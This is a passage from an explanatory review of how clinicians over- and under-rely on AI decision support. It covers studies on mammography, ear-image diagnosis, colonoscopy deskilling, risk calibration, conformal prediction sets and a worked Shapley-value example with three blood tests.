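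| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The table does not show how they would have read the same mammograms on their own, and no patient's care was at stake. Experience helped more in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which reports that practising physicians stayed accurate when a model gave fluent but wrong advice, while medical students deferred to it more.

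A model can also mislead experts when it fails to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not be the same in routine screening.

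This may not be specific to machines. In another experiment in the review, physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an "AI system" or a "human expert", and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. If people defer to any adviser when they are uncertain, a warning specifically about computers may do little. Training is not a reliable defence either. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it could not show whether the course had reduced the effect of those errors.

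### Dismissing good advice

Under-reliance gets less attention, although it can do more harm. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a reader study from October 2026, covers 1,300 diagnoses that clinicians made from images of the ear, before and after seeing a model's recommendation. The clinicians initially disagreed with the model in 499 cases. They accepted its recommendation in 395 of these, and 96% of those final diagnoses were correct. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, only 33 (32%) were correct.

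In the other 71 rejections the clinician's final diagnosis was wrong, but in some of them the model may have been wrong too, so under-reliance caused at most 71 wrong diagnoses. Over-reliance caused at most 13, the number of cases in which a clinician who disagreed with the model began with the right diagnosis and ended with a wrong one. Professors accepted the model's recommendation less often than senior residents did (66% against 84%) but were no better at choosing when to reject it. Their final diagnosis was correct in 11 of 26 rejections, compared with 14 of 30 for the senior residents.

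Anchoring may explain some of this, because experts can also anchor on their own first opinion. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians had stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with them. They also suggested that the physicians had written poor prompts, but the trial tested neither explanation.

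### Doctors who could see that the labels were wrong

In the mammogram experiment, the radiologists could not find out that the suggestions had become unreliable. Doctors who see what happens to their patients might notice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 people who reported that they worked as doctors.

Each participant treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the chance of recovery was the same in both groups. In the first experiment the drug worked equally well for everyone, and in the second it did nothing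 for anyone. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recover without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
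| Effectiveness rating, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, a typical participant left about 13 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated. Treating them would have produced six or seven more recoveries. In the second experiment, participants rated a useless drug as moderately effective, and rated it higher where the label led them to expect an effect.

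Participants who followed the labels also saw less evidence against them. A participant who treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients in the first experiment had only three untreated ones to compare them with. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the second experiment treated about 11 "lowly sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. That was enough to notice that both groups did about equally well, but participants still gave the drug a rating of 47.

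Trust did not predict reliance in the first experiment. Participants rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but the labels did not have more influence on the treatment decisions of those who rated it higher. A questionnaire about trust would not have identified the people most likely to be misled.

The experiments do not show that the labels influenced doctors because they came from an AI. They had no comparison group with labels from another source or without labels, and Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users without describing the labels as AI-generated. The doctors were not unreasonable to defer to the labels, since they knew nothing about the disease and may have assumed that someone had validated the system. This justifies their treatment decisions better than their final ratings, which they gave after learning whether each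 of the 60 patients had recovered.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

The evidence mostly does not support designers' hope that explanations would reduce over-reliance by exposing the model's mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, a barely significant gain. But there was no sign that the explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong, because their effect on how often participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between the two. If the advice is usually right, accuracy can rise without any improvement in that ability, as in the 100 invented cases.

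Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a cost-benefit account of when explanations do help. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking the advice against what they stand to gain from it, often without being aware of doing so. In a simplified form, a person checks when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the model is wrong, L is the loss that catching the error would prevent, and c is the effort of checking. An explanation helps if it lowers c. It also has to make checking cheaper than doing the whole task, or the person could just as well ignore the model.

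The researchers tested the account in five experiments with 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated model suggested the right exit about 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not measurably change over-reliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, since tracing a line is much less work than searching a big maze.

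The same route written as directions ("left, up, right…") worked no better than giving no explanation, presumably because tracing written directions through the maze is slow. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. This fits the inequality, because if the model errs one time in five, a check is worth at most a fifth of a cent with the small bonus and ten cents with the large one.

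Fok and Weld make a related argument that explanations help with decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They list 29 results from published experiments. In five, including experiments with mazes and trivia questions, the explanation let people check the answer, and the person and model together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation didn't let people check the answer, and no explanation clearly produced such a gain. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the experiments, so the neat split deserves some caution. They also count the study of the AI Clinician's sepsis advice as a failure, although nobody could mark those treatment decisions right or wrong.

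The account applies only partly to experts. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their mazes were low-stakes and fun for some participants, that their explanations were perfect, and that professionals may weigh effort and benefits differently. High stakes should make doctors check more, but each check takes a lot of effort for a tired doctor with 20 patients. Experts may also resemble people solving small mazes, because they can often judge a familiar case about as quickly as they can read an explanation of it.

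More fundamentally, many expert judgements have nothing like a wall to check against. At 4 a.m. nobody can verify that the intensive-care patient will deteriorate by noon. The table of contributions does not let the doctor check the 34%, but it can point to an input that the doctor can check, for example by repeating a lactate test. Sánchez hypothesises that this difference in checkability may explain why AI has helped more with finding lesions than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a flagged region by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this hypothesis directly.

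Making answers easy to check seems to work better than general warnings to be careful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews evidence on how people use AI advice, much of it from tasks such as AI-assisted search and question answering. It reports that cited sources and other features that make an answer easier to check have more reliable effects than explanations, which may only make the answer feel complete. In one study it covers, the warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how people used diagnostic advice.

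### Loss of unaided skill

Over-reliance and under-reliance are defined relative to the expert's own judgement. If long use of a model weakens that judgement, the model will outperform the expert on more cases, so following it will count as appropriate more often even though the expert has got worse. Researchers therefore also need to test experts without the model from time to time.

The best evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on live video. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* describes a study, published in August 2025, of four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The study covered 19 endoscopists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In procedures without the software, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 patients before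 the centres introduced it and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomising anyone to use the software, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

Two other studies found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software. They counted how often each endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

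| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group improved while using the software. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss in either group. But three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change. Beginners may also have been improving anyway.

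Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using the software in other procedures when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Skill might therefore decline during use and recover afterwards. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of 4,712 patients at one Japanese centre, also covers a period when only half of the examination rooms had the software. Detection in the rooms without it did not decline over three years. So continued use alone does not seem to explain the Polish result, unless growing experience in Japan offset a loss of skill.

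## Showing risk scores, confidence and the model's track record

Although a doctor cannot check one patient's risk score of 34% in advance, a hospital can check across many patients whether about 34% of those with similar scores had the predicted outcome. The usefulness of a score shown alone depends on how accurate that check finds the scores to be.

### What a risk score means

A score of 34% means that about 34 of every 100 patients who receive it should deteriorate within eight hours. A model is calibrated if its scores match the observed rates. To test this, a hospital takes past patients whose scores fell in a narrow band, such as 28% to 32%, checks whether about that share deteriorated, and does the same for the other bands.

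The check requires many patients. If the true risk is 30%, the count in a group of 100 will usually fall between 21 and 39 by chance alone, so a count of 24 doesn't prove that the model is faulty. In a group of 1,000, the usual range narrows to between 27% and 33%.

Developers sometimes claim calibration on weaker evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of models for joint replacement, describes four levels of calibration. The lowest requires only that the average score match the average event rate, so a model that gave every patient in the intensive-care unit a score of 10% would pass if 10% of them had the event. The second also tests whether scores are too extreme or too moderate. The third, which the review considers necessary for safe decisions, requires scores to match event rates within each band of scores. The fourth requires a match for every combination of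 patient characteristics, which would take far more patients than a hospital has. The review found several studies that had evidence for the lowest level but described it as if it supported a higher one.

A model can also rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient who had the event scored higher than a random patient who did not. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged, but the patient at 34% would drop to 17%. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* points out that calibration matters when a probability triggers an action.

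### From a score to an alert

To turn a score into an alert, someone has to choose a threshold. In principle it depends on how the harm of a missed event compares with the harm of a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, an alert is worthwhile when

9 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

where p is the risk, which means at any risk above 10%. If a miss is only twice as bad, the threshold is 33%, and the patient at 34% barely triggers an alert. A model that overstates risk in effect lowers the threshold without anyone having decided to.

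Even a good model gives many false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a model raises an alert for 90% of the patients who will have the event and for 10% of those who won't:

| Per 1,000 patients | Event affects 10% | Event affects 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have the event | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 50% | 8% |

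A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more affected patients. If false alarms for the rarer event fell to 1% of unaffected patients but the model caught only 60% of affected ones, it would produce six correct alerts and about ten false ones, and four of the ten affected patients would get no alert.

Overall accuracy hides all of this. For the rarer event, the model in the table classifies 90% of patients correctly, while a program that never raised an alert would classify 99% correctly. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns about such figures and adds that the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common the disease is, so one hospital's figure may not apply at another. Tonekaboni and colleagues cite earlier reports that even alerts with expert-agreed thresholds often went off without any change in the patient that called for action, which discouraged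 clinicians from using them.

### High confidence in a wrong answer

In a label such as "pneumonia, 85%", the percentage is the model's confidence in the diagnosis, which differs from risk. A 34% risk of deterioration means 66% confidence that the patient will stay stable, and neither number shows how precise the estimate is.

Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong in five of every 100 cases to which it assigns 95% confidence. Many models do worse. An image classifier usually gets its percentages from a softmax function, which converts the raw scores for all the labels into positive numbers that add up to 100%. If an X-ray shows a disease that is not on the model's list, the model still divides 100% among the listed diseases, and it may assign most of that to one of them. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, note that modern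 neural networks do not produce calibrated softmax scores without further work.

An expert can use a confidence figure to decide which cases to check again, and the figure would be more useful if it came with the reason for any uncertainty. Tonekaboni and colleagues separate uncertainty in the data, such as missing or noisy values, from uncertainty in the model itself. A doctor can repeat a spoiled blood test, but cannot fix a model at the bedside if it was trained on too few similar patients.

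People may stop checking advice when it is shown with high confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 members of the public solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with simulated advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. When the advice was wrong, participants abandoned about three in ten of their initially correct answers if it was labelled high confidence, compared with one in eight if it was labelled low confidence. Low confidence labels also made participants less likely to follow correct advice. They corrected about one in seven of their initially wrong answers when correct advice was labelled low confidence, compared with about two in three when it was labelled high confidence.

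Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the advice's confidence matched its correctness and by two points where it did not. The 20-point gain probably overstates the benefit of a calibrated model, because a calibrated model is sometimes confidently wrong and the experiment's "calibrated" advice never was. The two conditions also used different puzzles.

Professionals are vulnerable to misleading predictions too. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes experiments in which nurses judged how worrying a patient's condition was. When AI predictions were most misleading, the nurses were 96% to 120% worse at telling emergencies from non-emergencies than without AI. A 100% decline means they no longer distinguished between the two, and a larger decline means they worried more about the non-emergencies. The nurses found these cases easy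 without AI. Annotations on the predictions made no significant difference.

### Hiding the unreliable predictions

A system that can detect its own unreliable predictions could withhold them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 US clinicians, who diagnosed patients in acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease, any combination of these or none. The researchers selected 28 predictions, nearly all of them wrong. Some clinicians saw these predictions, and others saw the message "the model defers to you" instead.

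| For these 28 predictions | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians still missed somewhat more diagnoses than when working alone, which could be chance, and significantly more treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although everyone in that group had passed a check that they understood it. Seeing the model's scores for the other conditions may also have drawn attention away from the hidden one. A real system would do worse because it would have to find its own errors, whereas here the researchers already knew the diagnoses.

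### Prediction sets

A system can also respond to uncertainty by listing more than one answer. A prediction set is a list of labels that includes the right one at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. The usual way of building it, conformal prediction, works with any classifier. Cresswell and colleagues give the standard procedure, which for the chest X-ray model would run as follows:

1. Set aside past X-rays with known diagnoses that the model did not learn from. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, used about 500.
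2. For each one, compute s = 1 − (the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis). A large s means a bad miss.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, here 10%. Sort the n values of s from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 500 X-rays, this is the 451st. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new X-ray, list every label for which 1 − probability is no more than 0.85. In other words, list every label with a probability of at least 15%.

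If the model assigns an X-ray 85% for pneumonia and 9% for heart failure, the set of labels contains only pneumonia. If it assigns 46% for pneumonia, 38% for heart failure and 10% for a collapsed lung, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

The 90% guarantee assumes that the new patient comes from the same mix of patients as the 500. The new value of s is then equally likely to land in any of 501 positions, so the chance that it lands in the first 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model will produce long sets, as will requiring 99% instead of 90%.

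The 90% is an average over patients. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) states that if a 95% set contains diseases B and D, the patient has one of them with 95% probability, which is too strong for any particular patient. A 90% guarantee would still hold if four in five cases were easy and the sets included the correct diagnosis for 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. The guarantee can fail altogether at a new hospital with a different mix of patients.

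The guarantee also treats harmless and fatal errors alike. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to certify limits on severe errors in three imaging tasks. It could certify a 5% limit in two of them but a 1% limit in none, because the data included too few severe cases. Even if the model makes no errors, it takes about 300 severe cases to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and more if researchers test several claims at once.

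Clinicians could treat the length of a prediction set as a cue to the model's uncertainty. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* proposes retesting patients whose set contains both "tuberculosis" and "no tuberculosis". Longer sets are harder to act on, especially when the labels call for different treatments. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024) therefore builds sets of skin diagnoses that belong together clinically. These sets are closer to the broad hypotheses that experts often start with.

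### Do prediction sets help people decide?

Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 450 members of the public and three tasks: naming objects in photographs, identifying the emotion in online comments and classifying names in sentences. Participants were given either no help, the model's top three labels, or a conformal set that contained the correct label about as often as the top three did. In all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than people with the top three. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people with the top three. When the researchers made the sets longer without changing the model, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

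Most of the benefit came from sets with a single label, which amount to one confident prediction. The trial had no group that saw the top label with a percentage beside it, so we can't tell from it whether sets are better than an ordinary confidence figure. In the emotion task, the model's top label alone was right 67.2% of the time, well above people's accuracy with its help.

In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave 62 cardiologists simulated advice on ECGs, either as a single label or as a set of labels. The cardiologists who saw sets were more accurate, by about half a standard deviation in complex cases and two-thirds of a standard deviation among those with less than ten years' experience. A set has more chances than a single label to include the right diagnosis, which may explain much of the advantage.

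*Towards Human-AI Complementarity* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) proves that conformal sets, even when they meet their guarantee, do not in general give experts the highest average accuracy. This is because removing a wrong label helps only if the expert might have chosen it, and the standard procedure does not account for which diseases experts confuse.

### The model's record on similar cases

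Many products come with a figure for overall accuracy, but it may do little to improve users' decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 37.0% to only 49.8%. The more confident they had been in their own answer, the less likely they were to accept a conflicting one from the AI.

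A more specific figure is the model's accuracy on past cases like the present one. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared five conditions with 272 participants. Each participant used a table of personal details to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, and learned after every answer whether it was right. The model was right in 32 of the 40 cases. To find similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree to group people by whether the model tended to be right about them, then displayed the model's accuracy for the relevant group.

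| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and "correct 80% of the time" | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. Participants who knew the model's overall accuracy agreed with it more often than those who saw only its predictions, but they were not noticeably better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

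*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) presents these results as guidance for physicians, and describes the AI's record on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. However, the participants were US adults recruited online, not physicians, and the researchers chose the task because it needs no expert knowledge.

The original results do not support the claim about confident errors either. When the model was wrong and confident, participants who saw its record on similar cases had nearly twice the odds of following it as those who saw only the prediction. Those who saw its confidence had almost three times the odds, but the difference between the record and confidence groups was not significant. The record helped with the other errors, where it was below 80% and participants followed the model less.

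The design made this outcome likely because Behzad and colleagues chose cases in which the model's confidence and track record agreed, so whenever the confidence was misleadingly high, the record was too. The experiment therefore could not test a record where it would be most useful, when the model is confident about a kind of patient it often gets wrong.

Showing doctors the model's record on similar patients may still be useful. The clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed said they would keep using a tool only if it repeatedly proved right about their own patients, and displaying its record could give them that information sooner. But a record based on a dozen patients would be very imprecise.

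### Words, percentages and frequencies

The same score can appear as "high risk", as "34%" or as "34 of every 100 patients with this score deteriorate". Words are quick to read, but people disagree about what they mean. Fregosi and colleagues point out that 75% confidence counted as high in one earlier study and as medium in another. A percentage is precise, but the reader has to work out what it is a percentage of. The frequency format specifies the group, which makes it harder to mistake the score for a definite prediction about one patient, but it takes up more space.

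UC Irvine (2025) reports that people were better at telling a language model's right answers from its wrong ones when the wording reflected the model's actual confidence.

There is too little evidence from professionals to rank the formats. The experiment with cardiologists compared one label with several, and the respiratory-failure study compared showing clinicians the scores with hiding them, but neither presented the same number in different ways. A hospital could run that comparison cheaply by showing its own staff the same patients' scores in each format and recording which patients they would see first.

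## Scoring how much each feature contributed

A doctor who knows that a patient's risk is 34% still does not know which of the patient's results raised it. Feature contributions, usually Shapley values, are meant to show this. Lloyd Shapley devised the rule behind them in 1953 to divide a game's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. In a prediction, the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's score and the baseline.

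### Dividing 24 points among three blood tests

Suppose a simpler model gives the intensive-care patient the same 34%, from the same 10% baseline, using only creatinine, urea and lactate. Urea, like creatinine, builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The calculation starts from the model's prediction for every combination of known results:

| Results the model has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
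| None | 10% |
| Creatinine | 16% |
| Urea | 16% |
| Lactate | 20% |
| Creatinine and urea | 18% |
| Creatinine and lactate | 30% |
| Urea and lactate | 30% |
| All three | 34% |

The number of points creatinine adds depends on which results the model already has. On its own, it adds 6. When the model already has urea, creatinine adds only 2, because urea carries much of the same information about the kidneys. When the model already has lactate, creatinine adds 10, because this model assigns a higher risk to failing kidneys when lactate is also high.

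The Shapley value is an average over all these situations. The software gives the model the results one at a time, in every possible order, and records how many points each result adds when it arrives:

| Order | Creatinine | Urea | Lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, urea, lactate | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| Creatinine, lactate, urea | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Urea, creatinine, lactate | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Urea, lactate, creatinine | 4 | 6 | 14 |
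| Lactate, creatinine, urea | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Lactate, urea, creatinine | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| **Average** | **5.33** | **5.33** | **13.33** |

Each row sums to 24, so the averages do too.

The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the features in the set S. |S| is the number of features in that set, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out feature i. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set, and the first is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before it. For creatinine, the sets are none, urea, lactate, and both:

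(1/3 × 6) + (1/6 × 2) + (1/6 × 10) + (1/3 × 4) = 5.33

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions, none of which concerns whether the result helps a doctor. The contributions add up to the total, features that always add the same amount get equal credit, and a feature that never changes the prediction gets none. If a model's output is the sum of two smaller models' outputs, a feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions to those two.

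The number of combinations doubles with every added feature. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* describes a sepsis tool that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised for sale. The tool uses up to 22 inputs, and 22 inputs make about 4.2 million combinations for one patient. Software therefore uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model, or samples the combinations. SHAP is the best-known family of such methods, so clinicians often see the contributions called "SHAP values".

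### Reading the bars

A typical chart has a horizontal bar for each feature, with its length showing the size of the feature's contribution. Red bars point right for features that raise the predicted risk, and blue bars point left for features that lower it. The patient's chart would have three red bars, and the bar for lactate would be two and a half times as long as each of the others. Adding the three contributions to the starting value of 10% gives 34%.

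The 13.33 beside lactate is an average over the orders in which the features can be added, though it could be mistaken for the amount by which the score would fall if lactate were normal. If the model treats a missing lactate as a normal one, that fall would be 16 points, from 34% to 18%. The average is smaller because it includes orders in which lactate was added earlier and raised the score by less.

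A doctor might also mistake a contribution for a cause, which could affect treatment. High urea raises the score because past patients with high urea tended to do badly. Often this was because their kidneys were failing, and the urea itself may have done little of the damage. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* warns that contributions describe how a model behaves on its data and do not establish that a feature causes sepsis.

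Readers can also mistake a long bar for a target for treatment. Age can have a long bar, for example, but can't be treated. Dialysis removes creatinine and urea from the blood, so it would lower the patient's score without improving the kidneys.

The length of a bar does not measure medical importance. A very high potassium level can stop the heart, but its bar may be short if staff in the training hospital corrected it so quickly that few of those patients deteriorated. The length also depends on the baseline. If nearly every patient on a unit has low blood pressure, one patient's low blood pressure will be close to the unit's average, and its bar will be short however dangerous it is.

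### Shared credit and conflicting methods

Creatinine and urea have short bars partly because they share credit for the same information. If the model had only creatinine and lactate, its prediction would be 30%, and the same calculation would give creatinine 8 points and lactate 12. Adding urea cuts creatinine's bar by a third, to 5.33 points, though the patient's kidney function hasn't changed. If respiratory rate contributed 7 points, adding urea would move creatinine from above it to below it in the list.

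A doctor who looks only at the longest bars could therefore overlook the kidneys, although the two tests together account for 10.67 points. The problem arises in real tools such as the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which requires both creatinine and urea nitrogen. Scoring related features as a group could help. *Development of an automated machine learning-based prognostic prediction model*, a paper on septic shock, cautions that the ranking of features may change with the number of features, the sample size and the correlations among features.

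Developers can also score the features by other rules. They could record what each result adds when the model has nothing else, or how far the prediction falls when they remove that result and keep the rest:

| Rule | Creatinine | Urea | Lactate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to an empty record | 6 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| Shapley value | 5.33 | 5.33 | 13.33 | 24 |
| Remove from the full record | 4 | 4 | 16 | 24 |

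The removal scores sum to 24 only by coincidence. All three rows describe the same model correctly, but each measures something different. A doctor who wants to know how much the score depends on a lactate sample that may be spoiled needs the last row.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared Shapley values with removal scores on QCancer, a tool that estimates the risk that a patient in general practice has an undiagnosed cancer. For one fictional patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, loss of appetite and trouble swallowing, the estimated risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer was 31.9%. Both methods selected the same six features for the chart but gave them markedly different values. Methods can also disagree about the top factor, as they did for one patient in the Queensland prototype.

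Even two sets of Shapley values for the same prediction can differ. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so developers have to choose a replacement value. Rago and colleagues used the values of a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex. Others use values from past patients, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the current patient on the known results.

The choice of replacement values matters when features are correlated. Suppose a model uses creatinine and ignores urea. Urea gets no credit with random replacements, but it gets some with replacements from similar patients, because high urea suggests high creatinine. Random replacements are more faithful to what the model computes, while replacements from similar patients reflect what the urea test reveals about the patient. If a chart isn't labelled with the method used, the doctor can't tell whether the model used urea.

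### What clinicians understand from the chart

Clinicians seem to find the charts easy to read. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 15 nurses and 15 other care providers the sepsis tool's display for real patients, with and without Shapley values. The clinicians interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%). In all 240, they reported that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm had reached its result, and all 30 preferred the display with them. The study did not test whether clinicians treat sepsis better with the chart.

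People may be able to read a chart correctly without knowing what its numbers mean. Rago and colleagues tested 69 British medical students on four explanations each, and 86% of the students identified the most important feature in at least three. The students then had to choose the correct description of the percentages from four options. They did no better than chance for Shapley values and better than chance for removal scores, although the difference between the two methods was not significant.

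The question was hard because the correct answer for Shapley values was a vague phrase about "representative importance" across different configurations of the other features, while one wrong answer, "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature", was close to how many introductions describe a contribution. Still, a student who chose the option about changing a feature to its baseline value would have expected the wrong drop in risk, as in the lactate example, where the two figures were 13.33 and 16 points.

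Clinicians in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study in cardiovascular care, liked the colours and bars because they gave a quick overview. Several did not understand the units until someone explained them, and one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Some asked for normal ranges on the chart, which is sensible because a bar shows how the model used a result but not how abnormal the result is. Like the clinicians who saw the Queensland alert, many were pleased when the explanation matched their expectations.

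In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, 23 health professionals saw risk predictions for cancer patients with COVID-19. They found a contribution plot no easier to interpret and no more convincing than a simpler coloured bar showing only the score. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

### Adding a clinical explanation

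*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested whether adding a clinical explanation would make a Shapley chart more persuasive. The participants, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations, made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a model's advice. The advice came in one of three forms: the result alone, the result with a Shapley chart, or the result with the chart and a clinical explanation. Each form had six cases, and the researchers varied the order to balance its effects.

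Clinicians accepted the advice more often when it came with the clinical explanation than with either of the other forms. Those who reported more trust, satisfaction and usability also tended to accept the advice more. The result fits the evidence that experts want reasons framed in terms of their own hypotheses. A hospital that wants staff to use a reliable tool could reasonably start with such explanations.

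But the main outcome was acceptance, not accuracy, and higher acceptance can mean either less under-reliance or more over-reliance. Also, no group saw the clinical explanation without the chart, so the chart may have added nothing to the best-performing display.

Measuring trust has the same limitation. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of various kinds of explanation. Five found that explanations raised clinicians' trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. In one of those two, 41 medical practitioners reviewed chemotherapy prescriptions. Explanations made them more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them spot the incorrect ones.

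### Cancer risk scores in general practice

In a series of experiments, British researchers have studied how general practitioners (GPs) use QCancer. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) reports the earliest, in which 157 GPs read 20 cases of possible bowel cancer. For each case, the GPs estimated the risk and rated how likely they were to make an urgent referral, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (highly likely). They then saw the algorithm's estimate, but weren't told the algorithm's name, and could revise both answers.

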